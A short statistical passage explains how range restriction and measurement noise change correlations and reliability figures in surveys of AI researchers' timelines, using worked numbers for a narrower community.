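If the correlation is 0.5 among all researchers and a community's timelines are a third as spread out, the correlation within that community is 0.19. The combined share of short-timeline optimists and long-timeline pessimists rises from 33% to 44%, even though nobody answered carelessly and an extra year has the same effect as before. The 44% figure is correct for the community and misleads only if applied to AI researchers in general.

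Ordinary noise also matters more when people's views span a narrow range. If their stated dates have a random error of about three years, the reliability of their timelines is 0.96 in a group whose settled views have a standard deviation of 15 years, but 0.64 in a group where that standard deviation is four years.
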